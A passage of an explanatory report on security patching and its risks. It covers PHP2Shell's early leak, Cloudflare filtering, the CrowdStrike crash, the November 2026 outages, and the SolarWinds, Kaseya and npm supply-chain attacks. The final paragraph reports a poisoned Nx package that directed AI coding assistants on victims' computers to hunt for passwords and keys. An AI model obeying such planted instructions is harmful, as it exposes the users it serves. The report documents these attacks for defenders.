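The developers prepared the release quietly with Calif, OpenAI and Wiz and planned to publish it on 22 October, but word got out two days early. The times below are in UTC and come from the foundation, Krebs, OffSeq's *PHP2Shell in the wild* (2026) and EconoTimes' *PHP’s Emergency Fixes Highlight Reliance on Limited Security Staff* (2026).

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 20 October, about 15:00 | The two CVE numbers begin to circulate online |
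| 20 October, 21:57 | The first request that resembles an attack reaches decoy servers run by the security company OffSeq |
| 21 October, 03:02 | Cloudflare begins filtering attacks for the websites behind its network |
| 21 October, 13:40 | PHP releases the fixes |

For nearly 23 hours, it was public knowledge that a severe flaw existed, but no fix was available. Attackers may have known about it before then. *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) reports exploitation attempts from 17 October, three days before the leak. If these were real attempts, someone either had the details early or had found the flaw independently.

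Preparing many companies in advance shortens the exposure window after release but makes a leak more likely. If a project informs 50 organizations and each has a 1% chance of leaking the secret, the chance that at least one does is about 40%. Nobody has established how the PHP numbers got out, but the same risk applies to any flaw whose repair requires hosting companies, distributors and researchers to cooperate.

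#### Switching off

Several governments took websites offline before the fix existed, and Nintendo and other organizations shut down services while they dealt with the flaws, according to *Hundreds of websites taken offline as concern grows over two PHP vulnerabilities* (Greig, 2026). The European Patent Office's site and Japanese banks' services also went down.

Suppose a day offline costs an operator $10,000 and a break-in would cost $500,000. Going offline is then worthwhile if the chance of a break-in that day is above 2%, though no operator knew the real probability on 20 October. A site with little private data would lose less in a break-in and could stay up, while a government office that can do without its website for a day should be quick to switch it off.

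Few attacks succeeded in the first days. By 22 October Cloudflare had counted millions of attempts, but German, Dutch and Japanese officials knew of none that had worked (Constantin, 2026, *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says*). The BSI is Germany's cybersecurity agency. A day later there was still no confirmed victim, although VulnCheck had already shown a way around address space layout randomization (ASLR), one of the obstacles (Kovacs, 2026, *Mirai Botnet Operators Join PHP2Shell Attacks as ASLR Bypass Exploits Emerge*). A researcher then took about 19 hours to break into an unpatched server that its owner had baited with $2,000 in Bitcoin. A later SC Media UK headline, *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*, also suggests that successes were rare.

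The operators who went offline were therefore probably more cautious than they needed to be, but they could not have known that. The flaw was hard to exploit, which gave everyone else time to patch. Had it been easier, the same timetable would have left a million websites open to working attacks for most of a day before anyone could install a fix.

#### Sites that could not update

PHP released fixes for versions 8.2 and newer, but roughly half of all PHP websites run older versions, a researcher at the security company Detectify told Greig. If the supported half of a million PHP sites updates with an h of one day, and attacks begin one day after release, that half accumulates about 360,000 system-days in total. The other half, if nobody fixes it, accumulates as many in about the first 17 hours of attacks and keeps adding 500,000 a day.

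Some older sites are somewhat safer than their version numbers suggest. PHP also published source code changes for versions 7.4, 8.0 and 8.1, which a hosting company or a skilled customer could build into a working copy. Distributors repair some old versions themselves. Ubuntu's maker, for example, still issues security fixes for the PHP 8.1 included in Ubuntu 22.04, so a scan that looks only at version numbers counts some repaired servers as vulnerable. Some of this work depends on very few people. A volunteer, Ondřej Surý, prepared installable packages after PHP moved the release forward.

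PHP is also built into other products, including old home routers, network storage devices and Cisco appliances, according to the security analyst Sanabria. Their owners have to wait for the manufacturer to issue an update, and the maker of a twelve-year-old router may never do so. Sanabria advised patching public websites first and treating the devices as low risk as long as strangers could not reach them. This is sensible because it puts the effort where attackers already are, but it assumes that owners know which of their devices strangers can reach.

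As with Log4j, the customers who reacted fastest, updating on 21 October, had to update again in November. *PHP Readies Critical Security Updates to Patch Another RCE Flaw* (Arghire, 2026) reports that another critical flaw, in the feature that tracks the progress of file uploads, became public two days after the October update, and that PHP was only about to release the fix on 19 November. PHP had advised operators in October to turn that feature off, which protected those who did. *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities* (Arghire, 2026) explains that later on 19 November PHP fixed seven critical flaws, including one that the October release had only partly fixed.

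### React2Shell and the Cloudflare outage

React2Shell, the React flaw of December 2025, is a better example of preparation because it stayed secret until the developers released the fix on 3 December. Amazon reported that groups linked to the Chinese government tried to exploit it within hours. For companies that had to update their own websites, s was therefore close to zero.

Many of them had some protection anyway. A network company such as Cloudflare stands between visitors and its customers' websites and can read each request before passing it on. Cloudflare had written rules to block React2Shell attacks, and it switched them on for all its customers, including those on free plans. Hosting companies did the same on their own networks, so most attacks never reached the flawed code.

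Filtering gives customer-installed software some of the speed of a hosted service, because one company can protect many others without waiting for them to act. Suppose half of the million systems in the invented example are behind a filter that cuts their exposure by 90%. Exposure for the group with an h of 30 days then falls from 42 million system-days to 23 million, the same gain as cutting h to about 17 days.

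However, a filter can only block attacks it recognizes, and attackers can reword their requests until one gets through. In October 2026 Cloudflare was confident enough in its PHP rules to invite the public to try to bypass them, and someone succeeded. A filter also can't stop attackers who reach the server by a route that avoids it. Filters are only a temporary measure until the software itself is fixed.

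React2Shell also showed a drawback of this speed. Cloudflare's filter examined only the first 128 kilobytes of a request, while the Next.js framework accepts up to 1 megabyte by default, so an attacker could have hidden the harmful part after the part the filter examined. On 5 December, two days after the flaw became public, Cloudflare's engineers began raising the filter's limit.

They rolled out that change gradually, then found that an internal testing tool could not handle the larger size. The tool did nothing for customers, so they turned it off through a separate system that changes every server in the network within seconds. On servers running an older version of Cloudflare's software, this triggered a programming error that had gone unnoticed for years, and websites that depended on those servers began to return error pages.

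The outage lasted about 25 minutes and hit customers who accounted for roughly 28% of Cloudflare's web traffic. None of them had chosen the change, and many may not have used React at all. Cloudflare's customers share its filters, so a mistake in one can affect them whatever software they run. Twenty-five minutes offline is a minor harm for a website that the filter saved from a takeover, but a website with no React code suffered the same outage and gained nothing.

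### The customers' workload

How quickly a fix reaches customers also depends on their staff, and AI has given those staff more to install. Microsoft fixed more than 1,400 flaws in October 2026, by Krebs's count. A company installs the monthly Windows update once, however many flaws it repairs, so the work is less than that number suggests. But thirty fixes from thirty suppliers can mean thirty rounds of testing and installation. A concentrated supplier may therefore save its customers work even in a month when it discloses far more flaws than anyone else.

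Fixes for different products also arrive together. In the week of the PHP release, the developers of Node.js (software for running JavaScript on servers) and the media program Plex disclosed flaws too. That same week, attackers broke into two companies that serve programmers. Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, told Reuters that he knew of further serious flaws in critical software and expected "busy months ahead".

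After Mythos found flaws in Bank of America's systems faster than its staff could repair them, the bank brought in about 1,000 contractors in the second quarter of 2026 to work alongside some 3,000 of its own technical staff, according to *Bank Of America Engages Contractors To Address Software Weaknesses* (Faridi, 2026). The bank's chief executive, Brian Moynihan, described the arrangement to CNBC in October.

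Moynihan put the third-quarter bill at more than $200 million, but this is a poor measure of what patching costs. Neely (2026) points out in *Bank of America prices AI-exposed technical debt* that the sum also covers work on the bank's anti-money-laundering controls, which the bank did not report separately. Some of the flaws were in the bank's own programs and others in its suppliers' products, so the contractors did more than install suppliers' fixes. The bank expects the cost to fall once it has cleared the initial wave, according to *美国银行为修补Mythos发现的漏洞，招募1000名合同工* (2026) in the Chinese trade publication CBINEWS. That would fit a shrinking stock of old flaws, but the contractors were still there in mid-October.

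To see why a bank would hire so many people at once, suppose a team can test and install 100 updates a week and 120 arrive. After a year, 1,040 updates are waiting, more than ten weeks of work. If the team handles them in order, each new update waits ten weeks, however urgent it is. Adding a third more staff, as Bank of America did, would raise capacity to about 133 updates a week, but clearing the queue would still take a year and a half. In the model, h therefore depends partly on how many other fixes the customer has received.

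Attackers use only about one flaw in 400, so a team can shorten the wait for the fixes that matter by applying them first. Severity scores can miss the important flaws, as with Copy Fail. It helps to fix programs that strangers can reach from the internet first, and to move any flaw up the list as soon as someone reports an attack that uses it.

AI might also speed up testing, the slowest step for large organizations. Schneier on Security suggests that a model could try each update on a simulated copy of the customer's systems. The copy would have to include the unusual old programs that make customers afraid of updates, and these are often undocumented. The smallest firms have no testing team to speed up, so for them h depends mainly on whether the software updates itself or whether a host or network company acts on their behalf.

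## When an urgent update causes an outage

Remote updates shorten the time computers stay vulnerable, but a supplier that can repair millions of computers in minutes can break them just as quickly. On 19 July 2024, an update from CrowdStrike, a security company whose customers include many large organizations, crashed millions of computers.

### The CrowdStrike failure

CrowdStrike's main product, Falcon, looks for signs of an attack on a computer and blocks the attacks it recognizes. On Windows, part of Falcon runs in the kernel, where it can monitor every program that starts and every file that changes. Windows closes an ordinary program that makes a serious error, but a serious error in the kernel crashes the whole computer.

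CrowdStrike updates Falcon in two ways. It releases new versions with new code, and between versions it sends out small files of detection rules that let Falcon recognize a new kind of attack without a change to its code. One of these rule files caused the crash.

According to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), the problem began in February 2024, when the company released a version of Falcon with a new template for rules. The template covered the ways Windows programs pass data to one another, which attackers sometimes abuse. Its definition listed 21 fields, each of which could hold a pattern for Falcon to compare with a value from the computer, but the code that collected those values supplied only 20.

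For almost five months this did no harm. Every rule had a wildcard, a pattern that matches anything, in the 21st field, so Falcon never had to look up a 21st value. On 19 July CrowdStrike sent out two more rules, one with a specific pattern in that field. The next time Windows reported an exchange of data between programs, Falcon tried to read the 21st item in a list of 20. It read memory beyond the end of the list, and the computer crashed.

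CrowdStrike had several checks that could have caught the mismatch:

- The tools that built Falcon did not compare the number of fields in the definition with the number of values in the code.
- The 12 automated tests for the template all used a wildcard in the 21st field.
- A program called the Content Validator examined the new rules before release, but it relied on the definition's figure of 21 and found nothing wrong.
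- CrowdStrike stress-tested the template with one sample rule, but did not run each later rule on a working copy of Falcon.

These checks protected customers little better than one check would have, because they shared a wrong number or a wildcard. Knight and Leveson's student programs failed together for a similar reason. Microsoft's certification of Falcon could not have caught the faulty rule either, because it covers each new version of the program with the rule files that exist at the time, and CrowdStrike wrote the rule months later.

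CrowdStrike released new versions of the Falcon program gradually and let customers stay one or two versions behind, but it sent rule files to every customer immediately so that Falcon could respond to new attacks. Companies that had held back new versions therefore still received the faulty rule file if their version was recent enough to include the new template. CrowdStrike's *Technical Details on Today's Outage* explains that Falcon users on Linux and Apple computers were unaffected because those systems do not use the file.

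#### Recovery and losses

CrowdStrike replaced the file after 78 minutes. Microsoft estimated that about 8.5 million Windows computers had crashed by then. Those were less than 1% of all Windows computers, but many belonged to airlines, hospitals, banks and emergency services.

The corrected file could not repair most of these machines. Falcon starts early when a computer boots, so the computer loaded the faulty file and crashed again, usually before it could download the replacement. A technician had to start each machine in a special mode and delete the file, often in person. Many companies encrypt their disks, so the technician first had to find and type in a long recovery key for each computer. Some companies had stored those keys on servers that had crashed too.

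On 29 July, ten days after the failure, about 99% as many Windows installations of Falcon were online as in the week before it. All the affected customers had needed technicians at the same time.

Parametrix, which sells insurance against outages, estimated that the outage cost the 500 largest US companies, excluding Microsoft, $5.4 billion in direct losses. Healthcare companies lost about $1.9 billion and banks about $1.15 billion. Parametrix modeled these losses rather than adding up reported ones. Its estimate excludes smaller companies, governments and companies based outside the United States, so the worldwide total was probably much higher. Delta Air Lines, which canceled about 7,000 flights over several days, put its own loss at $500 million.

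#### What changed afterwards

CrowdStrike corrected the number of values and, on 25 July, added a check that stops Falcon from reading past the end of the list. It began testing every new rule and running tests with a specific pattern in each field. New rules now go to a small test group and then to successively larger groups, with a pause after each step while CrowdStrike looks for crashes and other problems. Customers can choose when and where to accept new rules. CrowdStrike also hired two outside companies to review Falcon's code.

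Microsoft worked to limit the damage that a similar mistake could do. It added a Windows 11 feature, quick machine recovery, that lets a computer that cannot start download a repair from Microsoft. From April 2025 it required the security companies in its partner program to release updates gradually and watch for failures. It also began building a way for security products to work outside the kernel, where an error would no longer crash the whole computer. CrowdStrike said in its root-cause report that it would use features of this kind as Windows added them, but that a strong security product still needed the kernel for some of its work.

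### When waiting is worth the risk

Staged rollout protects customers from a defective update but leaves most of them without the update for longer. Which risk is larger depends on four quantities:

- q, the probability that the update is defective
- O, the harm that a defective update does to a customer
- B, the harm that a customer suffers if attackers break in
- d, the number of days the supplier waits to see whether the first group has problems

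Let a be the chance on each day that attackers break into a customer who does not yet have the update. The members of the first group get the update on the first day under either policy, so the choice matters only to everyone else. If the supplier releases the update to all customers at once, each of the others can expect harm of q × O. If it waits and the first group reveals any defect, each can expect harm of about a × d × B. Staging is better when the second amount is smaller, which means

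a < q × (O / B) / d

Assume that one update in a thousand is defective, that an outage does as much harm as a break-in, and that the supplier delays the update by one day. A customer is then better off waiting if its daily chance of a break-in is below 0.1%.

| | Defective updates | O / B | Wait | Staging is better below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting example | 0.1% | 1 | 1 day | 0.1% a day |
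| Quick check | 0.1% | 1 | 1 hour | 2.4% a day |
| Slow check | 0.1% | 1 | 7 days | 0.014% a day |
| Break-in ten times as harmful | 0.1% | 0.1 | 1 day | 0.01% a day |
| Rushed update | 1% | 1 | 1 day | 1% a day |

The CrowdStrike file crashed computers almost as soon as they received it, so sending it to one group first would have revealed the defect within an hour. At the defect rate in the table, skipping that hour's wait would have made sense only if each customer had more than a 2.4% chance per day of a break-in that the new rules would have prevented. Few threats are that likely to hit any one customer. Even if a break-in did ten times as much harm as the crash, the threshold would be 0.24% a day.

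The harm of an outage also depends on how many customers it hits at once. If repair capacity is limited, as in the earlier example, the average firm waits four times as long after a failure at a supplier with four times as many customers. O and the threshold are then both four times as large for the bigger supplier, so it has more reason to stage its updates. A supplier that can undo a bad update remotely within minutes has a small O, and so has less reason to slow the release of urgent fixes.

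Customers who choose when to update would each like the others to go first and find any defects, but if they all wait, nobody finds them. A supplier can solve this by choosing which computers update first, starting with its own.

The formula leaves out the extra daily risk to those still waiting once the first group receives a fix, because attackers can then get a copy and study it. This does not apply to a hosted service, because the new code stays on the supplier's machines. The formula also holds only if the first group always reveals a defect. If it does so only half the time, staging prevents half as much harm and the threshold falls by half. A defect that appears only under rare conditions may pass through every stage.

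### How AI changes both risks

Faster attacks raise *a*, because a customer who waits even one day may face attacks for most of that day. Rushed fixes raise *q*, because a supplier with hundreds of flaws to repair has less time to test each change. Justin Cappos, a computer scientist at New York University, told the Associated Press that AI is better at exploiting problems than at fixing them (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*).

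Suppose the daily chance of a break-in rises fourfold, from 0.05% to 0.2%. If one update in a thousand is still defective, the threshold for updating at once stays at 0.1% a day, so a customer who was right to wait a day should now update immediately. If the share of defective updates also rises fourfold, the threshold rises to 0.4% and waiting is still better, but customers can expect four times as much harm as before.

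A shorter wait between stages reduces the harm of staging without giving up its protection. A supplier whose software reports crashes automatically can compare the first group with everyone else within an hour, while one that relies on customers' complaints may need days. AI could also help by reading those reports or testing an update on more combinations of hardware and programs, though a test only finds problems under the conditions that someone thought to include.

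Suppliers can also vary the wait by whether attackers are already using the flaw. Attackers used about one in 400 of the flaws disclosed in early 2026. If they break into 1% of unfixed customers a day when they use a flaw, an unfixed customer's average daily chance of a break-in is about 0.0025% per flaw. That is one-fortieth of the starting threshold, so a day's wait is right for an ordinary fix. Once attacks have begun, the chance is 1%, ten times the threshold, and the supplier should release the fix immediately or after a check of an hour or two.

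Large monthly updates make it harder for customers to install only the urgent fixes quickly. If an update contains 600 fixes and attackers are using three of the flaws, customers who want those three fixes quickly must accept the other 597 just as quickly. A supplier that releases urgent fixes separately lets its customers install those quickly and test the rest first, but they have more updates to install.

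### Five outages in six days

Between 12 and 17 November 2026, outages affected Microsoft 365, the US air traffic network, the bank JPMorgan Chase, the National Security Agency (NSA) and Apple. United Airlines and the hotel company Marriott had shorter disruptions.

#### Microsoft 365

Microsoft 365 is a hosted service that includes Exchange Online for email and Teams for messaging. It failed for many customers from 16:20 UTC on 12 November until 16:10 the next day, according to 365Fanatic's *Microsoft 365 outage 12 November 2026* (2026).

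A July update to the gateway servers, which pass customers' traffic to Microsoft's services, caused the outage. Under heavy load, a defect in the update made many processes wait for the same locked resource until the server ran out of computing power and memory. Microsoft had tested the update under load, but on older machines with fewer processor cores, where the problem is milder. It then released the update gradually over several weeks and saw no problems, according to Information Age's *Microsoft says months-old bug caused global outage* (2026).

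The update ran worldwide for more than three months before three conditions coincided. Teams had a separate problem and automatically moved its traffic to the gateway that also served email, nearly 14% of that gateway's capacity was out of service, and it was the busiest part of the North American day. Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026) of 20 November attributes the missing capacity to planned maintenance, while the preliminary version had blamed an unrelated problem from the previous day. Microsoft considers these conditions normal and says they would not have disrupted the service without the defect.

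When 14% of the servers are missing, each of the others carries about 16% more traffic. When one fails, its traffic moves to the rest, which makes them more likely to fail. Within two hours, more than 80% of the servers were unresponsive. If the remaining fifth had received all the traffic, each would have had five times its usual traffic. Restarted servers failed again as soon as the waiting traffic reached them. Microsoft divides its infrastructure into separate units that should have contained the failure, but another fault let it spread between regions.

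Microsoft could not quickly reverse the update by its usual methods because it was months old (Constantin, 2026, *Microsoft blames its Microsoft 365 outage on a dormant July bug*). Engineers had to write a new update that restored the earlier behavior. Customers could do nothing to speed up the repair, but they also had no machines to fix by hand. CrowdStrike corrected its file in 78 minutes, but its customers then needed days to recover. Microsoft's repair took almost a day and reached all customers together.

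Staged rollout would have prevented this outage only if the first stage had lasted more than three months. With a wait of 100 days and the other values in the starting example, the threshold is only 0.001% a day, so almost any security fix would be too urgent to delay. A load test on the newer machines would have been more likely to find the defect, and in far less time.

#### The air traffic network

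At about 3:30 p.m. Eastern time on 13 November, the network of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs US air traffic control, became unstable at 17 of its 22 centers that handle long-distance flights. The government halted departures nationwide until 8:15 p.m., the longest such stop since the attacks of September 11, 2001. Airlines canceled about 12,462 flights, though the FAA cautioned that the stop did not directly cause all of them (Hanson, 2026, *New ground stop details emerge ahead of Duffy, FAA chief grilling*).

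L3Harris, which runs the network for the FAA, had been replacing old copper lines with fiber-optic cable. It was installing a new router at a radio site in El Dorado, Arkansas, when aging equipment elsewhere began receiving roughly 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds, more than it could handle. The network recovered after L3Harris blocked traffic from El Dorado and from a radar site in Amarillo, Texas.

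The parties disagree about what went wrong with the router:

- L3Harris said on 30 November that two types of router were incompatible and that a change from copper to fiber had made this worse.
- The router's maker, Juniper, said that the device had worked as the installer configured it.
- Bryan Bedford, the head of the FAA, told Congress on 1 December that the cause was a new router on a flawed fiber line, according to Associated Press' *FAA leader explains how faulty technology in Arkansas disrupted air traffic* (2026).
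- Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy told senators a day later that a configuration error and poor monitoring had contributed (Airways Magazine's *Duffy Points to Arkansas Router Error in FAA Ground Stop*).

All four accounts concern the equipment upgrade, not a security fix. Attackers had set no deadline for the upgrade, so a was close to zero and the FAA had good reason to test each step slowly. L3Harris had already moved thousands of sites to fiber, mostly without interruption. Staging limits how many places receive a bad change, but it does not stop a failure at one place from spreading. The FAA would have needed equipment that ignored the excess traffic, or monitoring that found its origin sooner.

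#### JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the NSA

On Monday 16 November, a software bug affected internal hardware systems at JPMorgan Chase, the largest US bank. Because banks constantly exchange payments, its delays also slowed transactions at other banks (KIRO 7's *Glitch at JPMorgan Chase ripples across U.S. banking industry*, 2026). Those banks could be affected without using the faulty software themselves. JPMorgan Chase said that customers could still reach their accounts and that transactions were back to normal by the evening (Free Press Journal's *JPMorgan Chase 'Resolves' Technical Outage That Delayed Customer Transactions*). The bank did not say whether a recent change had introduced the bug.

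The next day, Apple's App Store, its music service and several other services were down for part of the day. Apple blamed an internal update but didn't describe it.

Also on 17 November, the NSA, a US intelligence agency, lost an internal network that carries classified information. The agency said this happened during routine maintenance. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, told Fox News that some systems did "not come back up" as expected after October's emergency PHP fixes, and that this had happened at the NSA.

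### Did security patching cause them?

Clayton's statement makes the NSA outage the only one of the five that an official has tied directly to a security patch.

| | Date in November | Stated cause | Stated link to a security patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft 365 | 12–13 | Defect in a July server update | None |
| Air traffic network | 13 | Router installed during a cable replacement | None |
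| JPMorgan Chase | 16 | Software bug | None |
| Apple | 17 | Internal update | None |
| NSA | 17 | Maintenance | PHP fixes, according to Clayton |

The broader claim still spread quickly. Senator Mark Warner said there was "good reason to believe" that the disruptions were unintended consequences of making systems safer. Clayton told a House committee on 18 November that the events were separate and came from "maintenance and technical changes", and Secretary of State Marco Rubio said that each had a different cause (ABC News' *US officials say recent tech outages caused by push to fix vulnerabilities* (2026)). Clayton's testimony supports a weaker claim than Warner's, because maintenance and technical changes include new cables and ordinary product updates as well as security patches.

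Microsoft's case is the most debatable, because the July update was a fix for an earlier problem. Microsoft did not at first say what that problem was, and it may not have involved security. Even if it did, Microsoft released the fix over several weeks, so haste is a poor explanation for the defect.

Experts interviewed by ABC News were divided. Arun Sundararajan of New York University thought the patching explanation was plausible because organizations now find problems much faster than they can fix them. Vasant Dhar, a data scientist at the same university, said nobody had fully explained anything and the public had received only "little bits of information".

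The timing might also be a coincidence. Downdetector, which collects users' complaints about online services, counts an outage as large if one company draws more than 50,000 US reports in a day. *‘The whole internet screams at once’* (Gioino, 2026) reports that Downdetector recorded four large outages that week, compared with the usual slightly more than one. If large outages occur independently at an average of 1.2 a week, the chance of four or more in any given week is about 3%, so one or two such weeks would be expected each year. The actual number was a little higher, since two other weeks in the past year had more than four. Mark Giles, research director at the company that owns Downdetector, considered the week partly a coincidence and saw no link between the outages.

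Downdetector's figures also show that, apart from the pandemic years, outages in the United States and Britain have become less common since about 2022. If the rush to fix flaws that AI finds had led to many more defective updates, large outages should have become more common in 2026. But October, when the PHP fixes came out, was quiet. The data record complaints rather than causes, and they would miss outages on internal networks such as the NSA's, which have no public users to complain.

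A better test would measure q directly by comparing the number of updates that caused outages with the number that organizations installed, separately for security fixes and other changes. Nobody publishes these figures, and no US agency keeps even a running count of outages. Of the five organizations, Microsoft has given the most detailed account, while JPMorgan Chase and Apple have each given little more than a sentence about the cause.

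## When attackers take over a supplier

A supplier's update system can deliver malicious code as efficiently as it delivers a fix. Before a computer installs an update, it checks the update's digital signature, which only someone with the supplier's secret key can produce. A valid signature shows that the update came through the supplier's signing process, but not that the supplier's programmers wrote everything in it. Attackers who insert their code into a product before the supplier signs it can therefore reach every customer who installs the next version.

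Many suppliers also have standing access to their customers' systems, such as a password, key or remote-control program that works at any time without the customer's approval. Attackers who steal this access can enter those systems without finding a flaw in them. The gang that exploited MOVEit had to attack every server running it, but attackers who take over a supplier need to break in only once, and what they do next looks like the supplier's ordinary work.

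### SolarWinds

SolarWinds, a US software company, makes Orion, a program that organizations run on their own servers to monitor their networks. In 2020 attackers hid a backdoor, a secret way into a computer, in Orion's updates. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence that the evidence pointed to Russia's foreign intelligence agency (*Hearing on the Hack of U.S. Networks by a Foreign Adversary*, 2021).

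According to SolarWinds' *An Investigative Update of the Cyberattack*, the attackers were in the company's network at least nine months before October 2019, when they tested whether they could add code to Orion. SolarWinds could not determine exactly how they got in.

Programmers write source code, and an automated process called a build turns it into the program that customers run. CrowdStrike's *SUNSPOT* explains that the attackers put a hidden program on SolarWinds' build server. Whenever the server built Orion, the hidden program swapped one source file for an altered copy and restored the original afterwards. It also checked that the altered copy would not cause an error, because a failed build would have led the developers to investigate. The attackers did not change SolarWinds' stored source code, so a reviewer would have found nothing wrong with it.

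SolarWinds released the altered versions between March and June 2020. Customers who updated promptly received the backdoor, while those who stayed on an older version did not.

Up to 18,000 customers downloaded an altered version of SolarWinds' software, but the company estimates that the attackers used it to hack fewer than 100 of them. Some customers never installed the download, and others installed it on a server without internet access, where the backdoor could not contact the attackers. In testimony published by the Justice Department, the FBI said that more than 16,000 customers were affected. A White House official said the attackers had compromised nine federal agencies and about 100 companies, HSToday reported, although some victims of the same campaign did not use SolarWinds' software.

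The security company FireEye, one of the victims, discovered the attack, as its chief executive describes in *Prepared Statement of Kevin Mandia, CEO of FireEye, Inc* (Mandia, 2021). In late November 2020, an alert showed that a second phone had been registered to receive login codes for an employee's account. The employee had not registered it. More than 100 FireEye staff looked for the intruders' way in, and after running out of other leads they took apart their copy of Orion. The update contained 18,000 files, and they had more than a million lines of low-level code to examine before they found the backdoor. FireEye told SolarWinds on 12 December and published its findings the next day, almost nine months after the first altered release.

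### Why the attackers pursued so few customers

One explanation for the gap between 18,000 and 100 is that each victim took a lot of work. The backdoor waited at least two weeks before it did anything. According to Microsoft's *Deep dive into the Solorigate second stage activation* (2021), the attackers then spent about a month choosing victims and preparing their tools. They made a different version for each computer, so that a victim who found one could not help others recognize theirs. Smith told the senators that Microsoft's engineers thought at least 1,000 skilled people had worked on the whole operation. That estimate includes the work of getting into SolarWinds, so it can't be used to work out how much effort each additional victim took.

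The attackers may also have limited themselves to avoid discovery. Suppose each victim has a chance p per month of noticing them, and one discovery ends the operation everywhere. With n victims, the attackers can expect to last 1/(n × p) months, which gives 1/p victim-months of spying however many victims they choose. Adding victims of average value therefore gains them nothing in total, and adding less valuable ones reduces the total value of their spying.

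The SolarWinds attackers had about 100 victims for about seven months, from May to late November, or 700 victim-months. If they had entered all 18,000 networks at the same risk per victim, they could have expected to be discovered in little more than a day. This estimate is rough because it relies on a single discovery, by a company that specializes in investigating break-ins. But it shows that even a spy with unlimited staff might have left most of the 18,000 alone. Mandia told the senators that the attackers seemed to care more about staying hidden than about completing their mission. They were active in FireEye's network for a few hours at a time, sometimes a week apart, according to Urgent Communications' *SolarWinds attackers lurked for ‘several months’ in FireEye’s network*. This pattern could fit either a small staff dividing its time or a cautious one.

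An attacker who wants to destroy data doesn't need secrecy or much labor per victim. Smith reminded the senators of NotPetya, malware that another part of the Russian government had spread in June 2017 through an update to a Ukrainian accounting program. It damaged about 10% of Ukraine's computers and stopped cash machines and shops' card payments. The SolarWinds attackers could have done similar damage to thousands of organizations, so the number of customers they pursued is a poor measure of the harm the altered updates made possible.

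### Kaseya

Kaseya sells VSA, which CBS News' *Up to 1,500 businesses compromised by latest ransomware attack, Kaseya CEO says* describes as a tool for maintaining networks remotely and automating their updates. Many of its customers are managed service providers, companies that look after the computers of small businesses such as dentists and restaurants. A provider can use its VSA server to install software on all of its clients' machines.

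On 2 July 2021, just before a US holiday weekend, the ransomware gang REvil exploited zero-days in VSA servers that Kaseya's service-provider customers ran themselves. The flaws let the gang control the servers without logging in and send ransomware to clients' computers the way the servers normally sent updates. TechTarget reported that Kaseya found no sign that anyone had changed VSA's code. The suppliers REvil had taken over were the service providers, not Kaseya.

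| | Total | Hit by the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Kaseya's direct customers | more than 35,000 | about 50 |
| Small businesses those customers managed | 800,000 to 1,000,000 | 800 to 1,500 |

These figures come from Kaseya (2021), which had an interest in describing the damage as limited. About 70% of the direct customers hit were service providers, according to Dark Reading's *Kaseya Releases Security Patch as Companies Continue to Recover*. If so, about 35 providers passed the ransomware to roughly 23 to 43 clients each, on average. The attack reportedly affected 200 to 300 clients of one Dutch provider, VelzArt.

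None of the customers who used Kaseya's hosted version appear to have been harmed. Volunteer researchers at the Dutch Institute for Vulnerability Disclosure (DIVD) had reported seven flaws to Kaseya before the attack, and REvil used some of them. Kaseya had fixed four of the seven for all customers by 2 July. It had fixed another, a leak of login credentials, in the hosted version on 26 June but had not yet released the fix for customers' own servers, according to Blockchain Group's *Kaseya Raced to Patch Before Ransomware Disaster*. The researchers wrote in DIVD's *Kaseya Case Update 2* (2021) that REvil attacked before they and Kaseya could finish the last fixes.

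Kaseya shut down its hosted servers within an hour of the first warning and told customers who ran their own servers to switch them off. CISA's *Kaseya Ransomware Attack* recommended the same. Kaseya had to phone customers who did not respond, using lists from DIVD.

REvil was limited by the work it had to do after the break-ins. The gang offered a single tool to unlock every victim's files for $70 million. Allan Liska of the security company Recorded Future told reporters that the gang had too few people to negotiate with so many victims separately, according to WRAL TechWire. Split among 1,500 businesses, $70 million comes to about $47,000 each. If the gang had been able to bargain with every victim at once, it would have had less reason to offer a bulk price that no single victim could easily pay.

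### Stolen credentials and poisoned packages since 2025

In August 2025 attackers used a supplier's standing access to copy data from hundreds of companies. Salesloft, a maker of sales software, owned a chat tool called Drift that customers had connected to their Salesforce accounts, where they kept records of their own clients. The attackers stole the tokens Drift used to log in to those accounts and exported records in bulk between 8 and 18 August. Google's threat researchers counted more than 700 organizations that might be affected. Cloudflare, one of the companies affected, found that the copied records included keys to its own systems.

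The following month a malicious program called Shai-Hulud spread through npm, the main public collection of JavaScript packages. It stole the credentials of programmers who installed an infected package, then used those credentials to publish infected versions of the packages they maintained, so it could keep spreading without the attackers doing anything. CISA reported that more than 500 packages were compromised.

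Both methods remain common in 2026:

- In August, one hijacked account on GitHub, the site where many programmers store their code, led to credential-stealing code in hundreds of packages, as Underhill (2026), in *GitHub Account Breach Fuels Shai-Hulud npm Supply Chain Attack*, describes.
- In October, attackers used stolen GitHub tokens to publish malicious versions of LiteLLM, a tool that connects programs to AI models (Arghire (2026), in *LiteLLM Compromised in Fresh Supply Chain Attack*).
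- In November, attackers used leaked credentials from the data-processing company Qubole to steal files and passwords from more than a dozen organizations, according to Arghire (2026), in *Over a Dozen Organizations Hit in Qubole Supply Chain Attack*.

Also in November, an attacker used 4,837 stolen GitHub accounts to plant a program that stole passwords and keys from projects' automated build systems. The program ran in at least 1,806 projects, according to *Attacker Used 4,837 Hijacked GitHub Accounts to Run a CI Secret Stealer* (The Hacker News, 2026). *New Supply Chain Attack Compromises Tens of Thousands of GitHub Repos* (Poireault, 2026) reports a malicious addition to tens of thousands of projects, including some of Uber's. The two reports may describe the same campaign.

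AI played a documented but small part in some of these attacks. Researchers at Palo Alto Networks judged with moderate confidence that a language model had written part of Shai-Hulud, because the code contained the kind of comments and emojis that models add. In another npm attack in August 2025, a poisoned version of the programming tool Nx prompted any AI coding assistant on the victim's computer to search it for passwords and keys. *Amazon warns AI is giving North Korean hackers a dangerous advantage* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported Amazon's view that generative AI was changing what malicious packages look like and helping a North Korean group disguise them. In all three cases, the attackers got in with stolen credentials or a poisoned package, and AI helped them write or hide the code or search a computer they had already reached.

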